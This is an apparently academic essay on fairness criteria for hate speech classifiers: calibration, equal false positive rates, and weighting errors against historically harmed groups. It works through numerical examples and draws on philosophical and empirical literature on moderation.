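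To bring both false negative rates to 0.7 percent, doctors would have to screen white patients above a risk of 0.9 percent and Asian patients only above 2.5 percent. White patients with a risk between 0.9 and 1.5 percent would then get screening whose burdens outweigh the expected benefits. Asian patients with a risk between 1.5 and 2.5 percent would miss screening that would probably help them.

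Using separate thresholds to equalize false positive rates has a similar drawback. A platform that considers false positives and false negatives equally bad should remove posts that are at least 50 percent likely to be hateful. If it lowers that threshold for group A and raises it for group B, it removes some posts by group A that are probably harmless and keeps some by group B that are probably hateful. This increases the total expected harm, given how the platform weighs the two errors.

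In the medical case, both errors harm the patient, through a pointless test or a missed disease. On a platform, however, a false positive harms the author, and a false negative harms the person whom the hateful post attacks. The higher threshold helps authors in group B, so group B as a whole loses only if its members are also the targets of enough of the hateful posts that now stay up. The claim that equal rates harm every group therefore applies to author groups only under particular assumptions about who attacks whom.

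### Calibration as the alternative

Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, fairness requires only calibration, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Long also considers calibration necessary once the thresholds are right. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, tests this view against a hiring example in which past discrimination has kept most women from getting the experience a job requires. A committee assesses 500 men and 500 women, and it correctly judges 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 90 percent of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

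| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Qualified and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified | 320 | 480 |
| Unqualified but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| Share of "qualified" verdicts that are right | 84% | 27% |

If a hiring committee's verdict of "qualified" is usually right for men and usually wrong for women, its verdicts are badly calibrated. But researchers who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and most people would agree with them. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore argues that three claims can't all be true: that miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, that hiring and criminal sentencing do not differ in this respect, and that miscalibration is unfair in sentencing. He tentatively rejects the third, at least where the miscalibration only reflects different base rates.

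He also uses Long's argument about Filbert against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10 percent chance of being judged qualified, and would have the same chance if he were an unqualified woman. The lack of calibration gives him no reason to wish he belonged to the other group, so by Long's reasoning he has no complaint.

A text-only classifier resembles the hiring committee when two groups word their harmless posts alike and their hateful posts alike. Its false positive rates are then equal without any adjustment, while calibration would require judging the same text more severely when its author belongs to the group with the higher rate of hateful posts. Anyone who thinks a post should not become more suspect because of what others in its author's group post has reason to prefer equal false positive rates to calibration here.

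Fleisher offers a simpler counterexample. A city wants to remove lead paint from houses, and because removal is cheap and missed paint could poison children, its system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead, so a score of 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores are therefore not calibrated, but nobody has been treated unfairly.

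In 2025, the philosopher Lily Hu questioned whether calibration ensures that a score means the same thing for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that an algorithm can be calibrated between Black and white people, or between men and women, but can't be calibrated across every group unless it is perfectly accurate. A score therefore has the same meaning only relative to the groups that someone chose to compare.

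Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that fairness requires neither calibration nor equal false positive rates. He is open in principle to adjusting decisions to equalize false positive rates, even if that worsens calibration. But he doesn't claim that courts should do this, because preventing crime and maintaining political legitimacy also matter.

### Unequal rates as evidence

Even if unequal rates are not unfair in themselves, they can be a sign that something is wrong. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) takes this position about a slightly different quantity, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. This ratio reflects how a decision-maker balances the two errors. Criminal courts follow the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security does roughly the opposite,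 searching many harmless travellers to avoid missing one attacker. Balancing the errors differently for white people and Black people would be like applying a different standard of proof to each group.

Hellman concedes that the ratio is an unreliable guide to the balance, because the ratio also depends on the strength of the evidence against people in each group. A gap therefore doesn't prove unfairness, but she thinks it should be investigated, especially when it affects groups that have suffered discrimination. Data about such groups are more likely to be wrong, and even accurate data may reflect earlier injustice. In the Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues examined, checking the labels would have shown that annotators were misreading AAE.

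However, her measure can miss that a classifier is less accurate for one group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of group A's harmless posts and misses 20 percent of its hateful ones, while the figures for group B are 4 and 40 percent. The ratios are the same, but both error rates are twice as high for group B, as might happen if the classifier handles that group's dialect poorly. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King use a similar ratio in a 2025 account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that decision-makers do not.

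Hellman also considers whether benefits to other members of a group can make up for unfairness to those whom an algorithm judges. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that a crime-prediction tool should be judged by whether it does a racial minority more good than harm overall, counting the crimes it prevents within that minority. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives many well-prepared men undeservedly low grades. Other men, who never took the exam, may benefit from less competition for jobs, but this doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. By the same reasoning, a platform that wrongly flags many Black users can't answer their complaint by saying that strict moderation protects other Black users from abuse. That benefit may affect what the platform should do overall, but the users it wrongly flagged have still been treated unfairly.

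Fleisher goes further and treats all the statistical criteria as evidence about fairness. He argues that an auditor should first decide which moral principles apply and what is known about the setting, then work out what results a fair system would produce, and only then look at the rates. A gap that would not be expected from a fair system is evidence of unfairness, though further facts can outweigh or cancel that evidence. He disagrees with Long about COMPAS. He thinks its unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence than its calibrated scores, because false positives deprive people of their freedom.

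Satisfying a criterion is also only evidence of fairness, and new facts can cancel it. The classifier that wrongly flagged no African-American users looks excellent by the one-sided reading, but it apparently flagged nobody in that group at all. Fleisher also warns against changing a system just to equalize the numbers. He compares this to hiding one's head in the sand, which removes the evidence of danger but not the danger itself.

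A gap in error rates is stronger evidence of a fault in some tasks than in others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues oppose forcing error rates to be equal, but they consider error rates useful for auditing speech recognition, where leading systems made twice as many mistakes with Black speakers as with white ones. Nobody would expect Black people's speech to be inherently harder to transcribe, whereas diabetes risk does differ between groups. Detecting hate in different dialects is more like transcription, because a post already has a meaning that other speakers of the dialect understand. A gap between dialects is therefore fairly strong evidence of a fault. The evidence is weaker when the gap is between posts that mention different groups, because harmless posts about a frequently attacked group may quote more of the attacks and be harder for anyone to judge.

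### When the costs differ

Long objects to changing thresholds to equalize rates, but he accepts different thresholds when a false positive does more harm to members of one group than to others. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is, so a higher threshold for the group that is harmed more "can be justified and even required". He suggests that pretrial detention may be such a case, because there are many reasons to believe that it is systematically worse for Black defendants and their communities.

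False positive rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further mistake may do more harm to families and neighbourhoods than the last. Other people may also draw harmful conclusions about a group that they often see accused. Long would weigh both harms when setting the threshold. Harm might also compound online, where a community that can tolerate losing one harmless post in a hundred may leave if it loses one in five.

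He does not settle whose costs should count. On one view, only effects on the person being judged may justify a different threshold. He asks whether courts might otherwise be more willing to detain irritating people, because fewer people would miss them. A second view counts effects on everyone, and a third counts effects on others only if they belong to the same group as the person being judged. A platform can't avoid this question, since nearly all the harm of a missed hateful post falls on people other than its author.

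Hellman is less permissive, arguing that American law allows an algorithm to use race to work out which facts predict an outcome, but forbids different cut-off scores for different races.

Equalizing false positive rates and accounting for the harm of wrongful flags can require opposite changes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of a harmed group's posts and 3 percent of everyone else's. Predictive equality would require the platform to close the gap, perhaps by flagging more of the harmed group's posts. But if a wrongful flag harms members of that group more, Long's reasoning supports raising the threshold for flagging their posts, which would normally lower their false positive rate further. So someone who thinks false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness can still defend a platform that deliberately makes them unequal.

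## How weighting one group's errors changes its false positive rate

If a platform considers it worse to wrongly flag members of a harmed group than other people, it can give those errors more weight in its classifier. With a weight of 1.4, each wrongful flag on the group counts as 1.4 wrongful flags on anyone else. The weight raises the threshold for flagging the group's posts, so the platform wrongly flags fewer of them but misses more hateful ones. How much the two error rates change depends on how many of the group's posts score between the old and new thresholds.

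### From a weight to a threshold

Let p be the calibrated probability that a post is hateful. Leaving the post up does harm only if it is hateful, and flagging it does harm only if it is not. If w is the error weight, the platform should flag the post when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × w × (cost of a wrongful flag)

Writing M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a wrongful flag, and solving for p, gives

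threshold = wF / (M + wF)

If a miss counts twice as much as a wrongful flag and there is no special weight (w = 1), the threshold is 1/3. With w = 1.4, it rises to 1.4 / 3.4, or about 0.41.

Suppose a group has written 1,000 posts, which a calibrated classifier scores as follows:

| Score | Posts | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
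| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 152 | 848 |

At a threshold of 1/3, the platform flags the 200 posts that score 0.4 or more, of which 88 are harmless. At a threshold of 0.41, it no longer flags the 100 posts that score 0.4, of which 60 are harmless and 40 are hateful. The next table gives the results for several weights.

| Weight | Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | FPR | FNR |
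|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 88 | 40 | 10.4% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 0.39 | 88 | 40 | 10.4% | 26% |
| 1.4 | 0.41 | 28 | 80 | 3.3% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 116 | 0.5% | 76% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0 | 152 | 0% | 100% |

In this example, a weight of 1.3 changes nothing, while 1.4 cuts the false positive rate by two thirds. Real scores are usually more spread out, so the rates change more gradually. But a reasoning language model's scores are bunched together, so a platform using one could raise the weight several times without effect and then suddenly see the rate drop. At a weight of 20, the platform flags nobody in the group, as Ahmed and colleagues' best classifier apparently did without any weight.

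Whether raising the threshold from 1/3 to 0.41 is an improvement depends on whether one accepts the weight. Without it, each wrongful flag counts as 1 and each miss as 2. The errors then add up to 168 at the lower threshold and 188 at the higher one, so the change makes things worse by 20. With the weight, each wrongful flag counts as 1.4, and the totals are about 203 and 199, a small improvement.

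The formula isn't designed to equalize false positive rates. If everyone else's posts had the same scores but no weight, the weight would create a gap, with the group at 3.3 percent and everyone else at 10.4 percent. If the group started with a higher rate than others, the same weight could narrow the gap, close it or reverse it.

### Leben's parole example

The costs and the weight of 1.4 come from Leben, who invented a parole system that rates 800 prisoners:

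| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, rated high risk | 270 | 90 |
| Would reoffend, rated low risk | 20 | 50 |
| Peaceful, rated high risk | 30 | 10 |
| Peaceful, rated low risk | 280 | 50 |
| FPR | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| FNR | 6.9% | 35.7% |

Leben gives each outcome a utility that combines the effects on the prisoner and on the public. Detaining someone who would reoffend is worth 300 and releasing that person is worth −300, a difference of 600. Detaining a peaceful prisoner is worth −200 and releasing that person is worth 100, a difference of 300. Wrongly releasing someone therefore loses twice as much utility as wrongly detaining someone, so detention has the higher expected utility when the probability of reoffending is above 300 / 900, or 1/3.

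Leben then suggests that keeping peaceful Black prisoners in jail may do more social harm, because it continues a historical cycle of deprivation. He multiplies both utilities for peaceful Black prisoners by 1.4, which raises the difference between them from 300 to 420. Leben does not calculate thresholds, but with this change the threshold for Black prisoners becomes 420 / 1,020, or 0.41.

Leben stipulates the utilities, and small choices in them affect the thresholds. The table counts 400 units of violence twice, as a gain when detention prevents it and as a loss when release allows it. If each harm counted only once, the same assumptions would give thresholds of 0.40 without the weight and 0.48 with it.

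Leben expects that maximising the weighted utility will also bring the groups closer to parity. This is plausible for false positives, since a higher threshold would lower Black prisoners' false positive rate from its current 16.7 percent. But the higher threshold would widen the gap in false negatives, because the system already misses 36 percent of Black reoffenders and only 7 percent of white ones.

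The source of the 1.4 is a bigger problem. Leben divides the reoffending rate of Black prisoners (70 percent) by that of white prisoners (48 percent). This ratio does not measure how much either group has suffered or how much more a wrongful detention would hurt one than the other. Past deprivation may have raised the Black prisoners' rate, but so could many other things, and a group can suffer severe persecution without having a high crime rate. The method would give a perverse result for the users that Ahmed and colleagues studied. Annotators labelled 5.9 percent of the African-American users hateful and 11.1 percent of the others, so the weight would be 0.53. Wrongly flagging an African-American user would count about half as much as wrongly flagging anyone else, and the threshold for that group would fall to 0.21.

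A better argument for a weight that depends on base rates has nothing to do with history. A score calibrated within each group combines the evidence about an individual with the group's base rate. In Leben's example, the odds of reoffending are 140 to 60 for Black prisoners, about 2.5 times the odds of 290 to 310 for white prisoners. A weight of 2.5 would exactly cancel this difference, so the system would need equally strong individual evidence to detain a prisoner of either race. Leben's weight of 1.4 cancels part of it. Someone who objects to judging people by their group's statistics might want such a weight even for a group that nobody has ever mistreated.

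### Weights in welfare economics

A standard way for economists to value groups differently is to imagine a planner who multiplies each person's welfare by a weight and adds up the results. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, describe two familiar cases. A utilitarian planner, following Jeremy Bentham, gives everyone the same weight, while a planner following John Rawls gives all the weight to whoever is worst off.

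In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) apply group weights to admissions for a programme with limited places. The planner predicts how well each applicant would do, multiplies the prediction by the weight of the applicant's group, and admits people from the top until the places run out. If the disadvantaged group has a weight of 1.4 and the other group a weight of 1, a disadvantaged applicant with a predicted outcome of 0.5 ranks level with an applicant from the other group at 0.7. This gives each group its own threshold, which is lower for the disadvantaged group because admission is a benefit. In hate speech detection, the same concern for the group raises its threshold because a flag is a burden.

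The planner's weights affect only the thresholds. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that a preference for fairness can change how someone uses a prediction but should not change the prediction itself. They therefore oppose hiding race from the algorithm, and in their college admissions example, including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency. In Leben's approach, the designer instead attaches the weighted utilities to the training data, and the algorithm learns from them. Keeping the weight in the threshold lets a platform change it without retraining and lets an outsider check what it is.

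According to Rambachan and colleagues, this conclusion holds even when the labels are biased, as long as they still contain some information about the truth. The planner first corrects the predictions for what she believes about the bias, then applies her weights. These two steps are easy to confuse in hate speech detection. Suppose a classifier trained on biased labels gives a post in AAE a score of 0.5, but people who know the dialect would estimate a 0.2 chance that it is hateful. With a removal threshold of 1/3, correcting the score is enough to keep the post up, without any weighting by group. If the corrected chance were 0.38, the post would stay up only because of the weighting.

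Hu and Chen also prove that for any classifier that minimises a standard measure of error, some set of welfare weights would make its decisions optimal. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2021) uses such "inverse welfare weights" to study power, by asking whose welfare a decision-maker must value most for the actual decisions to make sense.

Using different thresholds for two groups also implies a relative weight on their false positives. If misses are equally bad in both groups, that weight is the ratio of the thresholds' odds. A platform that equalises false positive rates by flagging group A's posts at 50 percent and group B's at 60 percent acts as if wrongly flagging a post from group B were 1.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging one from group A. In the diabetes example of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, equalising false negative rates required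 thresholds of 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients. Those thresholds would be best for someone who thought needless screening was 2.8 times as bad for an Asian patient as for a white patient. So equalising error rates usually means weighting the groups' errors unequally, by an amount that nobody chose.

A single threshold for everyone can also weight people's welfare unequally. If a wrongful flag does 1.4 times as much harm to members of one group, a platform that treats all wrongful flags as equally bad values each unit of their welfare at only 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71, of a unit of anyone else's. The error weight w therefore combines how much a wrongful flag harms someone with how much priority that person's welfare should have. Two people could agree that w should be 1.4 for different reasons, one because they believe the harm to this group is greater and the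 other because they believe equal harm to this group matters more.

A fairness rule can also include a weight directly. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, proposes equalizing the average harm from errors across groups instead of the error rate. His example is loans that a bank wrongly refuses to people who would have repaid. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as is commonly assumed, a refusal hurts someone earning $25,000 a year 4.8 times as much as someone earning $120,000. If everyone in one group earned $25,000 and everyone in the other earned $120,000, his rule would allow the bank to wrongly refuse the richer group 4.8 times as often. Ramnarayan says the rule doesn't directly account for historical injustice, although it would help many groups that have suffered it.

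Ramnarayan's rule and the cost formula give different results for the same weight. Suppose the false positive rate for everyone else is 10.4 percent and a wrongful flag hurts a harmed group 1.4 times as much. Ramnarayan's rule would divide 10.4 by 1.4 and set the group's rate at 7.4 percent. The cost formula gave 3.3 percent with the example's scores, and with other scores it could give almost any rate between 0 and 10.4 percent. Anyone who proposes a weight therefore has to say whether it applies to the costs or to the rates.

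### Better information and training data

A platform can also lower a group's false positive rate without missing more hate by improving the classifier. In the example, 100 posts scored 0.4, and 40 of them were hateful. Suppose the classifier now also uses the conversation around each post, and 50 of these posts score 0.1 while the other 50 score 0.7. There are still 40 hateful posts, but the classifier separates them better from the rest.

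| | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, w = 1 | 88 | 40 | 10.4% | 26% |
| Original scores, w = 1.4 | 28 | 80 | 3.3% | 53% |
| Better scores, w = 1 | 43 | 45 | 5.1% | 30% |

Better information halves the false positive rate but adds five misses. By the earlier count, the error total falls from 168 to 133. Even someone who accepts the weight should prefer the better scores to the higher threshold, because they give a weighted error total of about 150 rather than 199.

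Real attempts have been less successful. Xia and colleagues tried adversarial training. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to predict whether the tweet is abusive and an adversary uses to predict whether it is in AAE. Training adjusts the encoder so that its numbers improve the classifier's predictions but leave the adversary's no better than guesses, so that the classifier has to rely on something other than dialect.

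On the larger of the two collections of tweets that Sap and colleagues examined, adversarial training lowered the rate at which the classifier wrongly called AAE tweets abusive from 20.9 to 17.7 percent. The rate for wrongly calling them hateful fell from 3.2 to 2.6 percent, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the smaller collection, the rate for wrongly calling them offensive rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent, a difference of about two tweets. The adversary could still detect the dialect to some extent, and when Xia and colleagues trained for longer, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse.

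Xia and colleagues report false positive rates for AAE, but not how many abusive AAE tweets the new classifier missed. Their results therefore don't show whether it got better at telling abusive AAE tweets from harmless ones or just flagged fewer AAE tweets. Its average F1 score over all tweets rose slightly, which is some evidence that it did more than raise a threshold. In 2021, Halevy, Harris and colleagues tried a different design, an ensemble of several classifiers.

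Twitter tested extra training data on a model it used to stop borderline abusive tweets from being recommended to people who did not follow the author. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) looked for words that were common in the model's false positives. They found names of identity groups, reclaimed slurs and words such as "racist", which people often use to object to abuse. They then added about 46,000 tweets containing such words, most of them harmless, to a training set of about 515,000.

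To measure the effect on a word, Yee and colleagues calculated how often an abusive tweet without the word scored higher than a harmless tweet with it. A low figure means the word makes harmless tweets look abusive. The gap between the highest and lowest figures shrank from 0.317 to 0.264, but the figure improved for some words and got worse for others, and they ran further experiments without finding out why. They call the gains in fairness minimal. A summary measure of precision and recall fell slightly, from 0.657 to 0.645, but the drop was smaller than the measure's margin of uncertainty.

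These studies tested a kind of classifier that language models are now replacing. They show that better training data can lower false positives with little loss of accuracy, but not reliably. Weighting one group's errors has a more predictable effect, because a platform can calculate from its classifier's scores how many harmless posts a new threshold will spare and how many hateful ones it will miss.

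### Raising everyone else's rate

A platform could also close a gap by levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this can stigmatise the group it is meant to help and weaken solidarity between groups. They also find that fair machine learning researchers rarely collect the evidence that would justify it.

Suppose the harmed group and everyone else have identical sets of 1,000 posts and scores, but different thresholds give the harmed group a false positive rate of 10.4 percent and everyone else a rate of 3.3 percent. If the platform flags everyone else's posts at random until the rates match, it will flag about 60 more harmless posts and catch about six more hateful ones. Members of the harmed group will still be as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. If the platform instead lowers everyone else's threshold from 0.41 to 1/3, it will also flag about 60 more harmless posts,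 but it will catch 40 more hateful ones. Some of those 40 may attack the harmed group, so its members could benefit, but from the platform catching more hate and not from the equal rates.

Hu and Chen prove that tightening a parity requirement between groups can produce a classifier that gives both groups fewer favourable decisions than before. Weighting one group's errors cannot cause this levelling down if the platform leaves the other groups' threshold unchanged.

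### Who bears the extra misses

In the example, the higher threshold leaves up 60 more harmless posts and 40 more hateful ones, all by members of the harmed group. The weighting harms the people those 40 hateful posts attack. They may belong to the same group, as when a Black user attacks Black women or gay Black people, or to another group with its own history of persecution. Yee and colleagues point out that marginalised groups are also more often the targets of abuse.

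Whether the group gains overall depends on how many of the extra misses attack its own members. Without the weight, the 60 spared posts are worth 60 units, and the 40 misses do 80 units of harm. The group as a whole is better off if fewer than three quarters of those misses attack its own members. The rest of the harm falls on people outside the group.

A consistent platform would ask whether the targets deserve a weight as well. If v is the weight for misses, the condition for flagging becomes

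p × v × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × w × (cost of a wrongful flag)

If every hateful post attacked someone from a harmed group, and the platform applied the same weight of 1.4 to those people, v and w would cancel out and the threshold would return to 1/3. In the example, a much smaller share of such posts is enough to undo the effect. If only a share s of hateful posts attack someone from a harmed group, the average weight for misses is 1 + 0.4s, and the platform should leave up the posts that score 0.4 only if s is below one in eight. Above that share, the platform flags exactly the same posts with both weights as it would with neither.

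That share is unlikely to be so small. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) found that hateful tweets most often attacked people for their race, ethnicity or national origin, followed by their gender. Some of those targets will belong to groups without a history of persecution, and the mix may differ for tweets by members of harmed groups. Still, a platform that weights only wrongful flags needs a reason to think that those flags hurt harmed groups more than the hate it misses does.

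If a platform raises the threshold for flagging posts about Muslims, it will leave up more harmless posts about Muslims, but every additional hateful post it misses will also attack Muslims. This conflict is less direct when the threshold depends on the author's group, so weighting wrongful flags by who wrote a post is easier to defend than weighting them by whom the post is about.

### The trade-off on a real platform

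The invented scores make hate look easier to detect than it is. Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers on an enlarged version of the HateDay data, in which an average of 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful across eight languages. They compared Perspective with widely used open models and chose the best for each language. No threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall (the share of hateful tweets the classifier catches).

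Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1 and a random one scores about the base rate, here around 0.003. The best models' scores ranged from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French, with English at 0.11.

About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, flagging the top 3,200 would catch roughly 145 of them and wrongly flag about 3,055 others. The false positive rate would be about 3.1 percent and the false negative rate about 50 percent, close to the 3.3 and 53 percent in the weighted example. But fewer than 5 percent of the flags would be correct, compared with 72 percent in that example.

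Flagging all 3,200 tweets makes sense only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a wrongful flag. With an error weight of 1.4, a miss would have to be about 29 times as bad. If a miss were only twice as bad, as in Leben's example, a platform should remove a tweet automatically only when the chance of hate was above 1/3. With these classifiers, the platform would then miss most of the hate even before applying a weight.

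Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025 that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. They gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no answer. It caught much of the hate but had very low precision. Because it returned no scores, a platform could not weight one group's errors by adjusting a threshold.

They conclude that platforms should use classifiers to choose which posts people review, not to remove posts automatically. In the example, the platform could send the 100 posts that scored 0.4 to human reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the false positive rate would fall to 3.3 percent, as it did with the weight, but the false negative rate would stay at 26 percent. Tonneau and colleagues assume that three reviewers check each tweet and that each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour for $20. Under those assumptions, checking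 these 100 posts would cost about $60.

On a whole platform the cost is larger but not prohibitive. In the simulation, as many moderators as Twitter reported in 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of people's exposure to hate, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80 percent of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. In reality, four in five hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted, so the people they attacked had little protection to begin with.

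Reviewers make mistakes, and the annotators in the study agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral. A majority vote among three reviewers corrects a careless mistake by one of them, but not a misreading that all three share. To spare harmless posts in African American English, the platform would need reviewers who know the dialect.

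## Reasons for giving a historically harmed group's errors more weight

A platform can calculate how an error weight of 1.4 would change its error rates, but this does not show that 1.4 is a better choice than 1 or 3. Most people who have defended extra leniency for a harmed group were writing about courts, hiring or lending. Some of their arguments apply to hate speech better than others, and even the good ones support different weights.

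### A protective tool that penalises the people it protects

One argument starts from Ahmed and colleagues' point that wrongful flags punish the people a hate classifier is supposed to protect. A platform that introduces a classifier to shield Black users from abuse defeats its purpose if the classifier mostly removes those users' harmless posts.

That is true in the extreme case, but most classifiers also do some good. Suppose a classifier removes 500 attacks on a group in a month and wrongly removes 100 of the group's own harmless posts. If a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful flag, the classifier prevents 1,000 units of harm to the group and causes 100. Even if each wrongful flag counted five times as much, the group would still be better off with the classifier. Missed attacks also defeat the classifier's purpose, and a higher threshold can let more of them through.

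The argument is more convincing as a claim about how the harms of moderation should be shared. Wrongful flags are one of those harms, and it seems unfair for more of them to fall on the people whom hate already hurts most. This supports the one-sided reading of predictive equality. Aiming for a false positive rate below other groups' would require a further premise, such as that the people who suffer most from hate should bear less than an equal share of the errors.

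### When a wrongful flag does more harm

Long accepts a higher threshold for a group that suffers more from each false positive. To apply this to hate speech detection, someone would still have to show that a wrongful flag harms members of a historically silenced group more than it harms other people.

The most detailed argument of this kind is about pretrial detention. Marilyn Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, imagines a risk tool with a false positive rate of 20 percent for both Black and white defendants. (She defines this rate as the share of detained defendants who would not have reoffended, which is 1 minus precision, but her argument also works for the standard false positive rate.) Many majority-Black neighbourhoods already have a large share of their residents in jail. Each further detention there separates more children from their parents, removes more people from churches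 and neighbourhood associations, and leaves other residents with fewer contacts who could help them find work. She cites research in which people in such neighbourhoods had more mental illness whether or not they had been in jail. White neighbourhoods seldom have such a large share of residents in jail, so the same error rate does less damage there.

Zhang also describes harm that people can suffer before a system makes any error about them. People who know that a surveillance system often mistakes members of their group for criminals may avoid places that use it. Similarly, a social media user who has seen friends suspended for writing in AAE might switch to standard English or stop posting.

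Evidence about jail isn't enough to decide the question for speech. Removing a post doesn't take a parent away from a child, and a wrongful suspension may do the most harm to a shopkeeper of any race who sells everything through one account. But a platform can rarely tell how much a flag hurts a particular person, so using a group average may be better than assuming that everyone suffers equally. This is reasonable if somebody has measured the average, for instance by comparing how many harmless users in each group stop posting after a wrongful flag.

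If repeated errors make each new error more harmful, that extra harm shrinks as the error rate falls. Suppose one more wrongful flag does 1 + 20*r* units of harm to a community, where *r* is the share of its harmless posts that the platform already flags. If *r* is 5 percent for the harmed group and 2 percent for everyone else, one more wrongful flag does 2 units of harm in the harmed group and 1.4 elsewhere, so the group's errors get a weight of about 1.4. Once the platform lowers the group's rate to 2 percent, the harm is equal and the weight is 1. The classifier's own accumulated errors therefore justify lowering the group's rate to match everyone else's, but no further. Justifying a lower rate would require a source of extra harm outside the classifier, like the existing incarceration rates in Zhang's example.

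### Priority for people who are worse off

Someone might give more weight to errors against a historically harmed group even if a wrongful flag hurts everyone equally. Prioritarianism, a view that the philosopher Derek Parfit made prominent, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If members of a harmed group are worse off on average, a prioritarian would care more about sparing them a wrongful flag than about sparing others.

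Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that it is worse to burden people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, but points out that this concern has no particular connection to race or any other social group. Suppose 40 percent of a harmed group and 10 percent of everyone else are badly off, and a prioritarian counts harm to a badly off person double. The average weight is then 1.4 for the harmed group and 1.1 for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.27. If errors are weighted by group, every member of the harmed group gets that extra weight, including the 60 percent who are not badly off. Badly off people outside the group get no extra weight, although the same principle would count harm to them double.

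Group membership may still be the best information a platform has about who is worst off, and giving those users rough priority may be better than giving them none. Eidelson accepts priority for the worst off as a supporting reason for rules against discrimination but doubts that it can be the main one. He observes that an employer who wanted to help the worst off might do more by giving them the money that following such rules would cost. Similarly, the worst-off users of a platform may need protection from abuse more than leniency for borderline posts.

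In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) give priority to disadvantaged groups without comparing anyone's welfare. They argue that sensors, censuses and medical research have long worked better for people who are better off, which helps to keep them better off. Developers who put disadvantaged groups first help to remedy that history and avoid adding to it.

Giving a historically harmed group priority when building a model is different from giving more weight to the errors that affect it. Relabelling posts with annotators who know African American English would improve the model's performance, whereas raising the threshold for flagging a post would reduce wrongful flags but miss more hate speech. Lazar and Stone want developers to test a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and let people with the authority to decide choose among them. They warn that developers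 who shape predictions to build their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process.

Under Lazar and Stone's principle, poor performance is wrong only if developers could avoid it without disproportionate harm to advantaged groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that because groups' data differ, even the best model for each group will generally not perform equally well for all groups. Lazar and Stone treat a gap with such an innocent cause as less serious. They would take a gap caused by annotators misreading AAE more seriously, especially at a powerful company. Read literally, their principle would also require a platform to improve its classifier for a disadvantaged group that already had the lowest error rates, if it could do so with little harm to others.

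### Repair for earlier errors

If a platform's classifiers have wrongly removed a group's posts for years, the platform may owe the group more than an end to those errors. Ahmed and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that an unequal rate could help correct past bias. The argument depends on three premises: that the earlier errors wronged the group, that someone therefore has a duty to repair the damage, and that a period of unusually low error rates for the group is a suitable way to repair it.

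The philosopher Erin Kelly makes the second premise easier to accept by arguing, in *Reparative justice* (2018), that people can owe repair without being fully to blame. They must be at fault enough that it is better for them to bear the burden than for it to fall on their victims or be shared by people who did nothing wrong. A company that trained its classifier on careless labels might well meet that standard.

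But her comparison makes the third premise harder to accept. A higher threshold costs the company almost nothing, and the burden falls on the people attacked in the hateful posts that it now misses. The company would bear the burden itself if it reviewed its old suspensions, restored the accounts it had wrongly closed and paid for reviewers who know the dialect.

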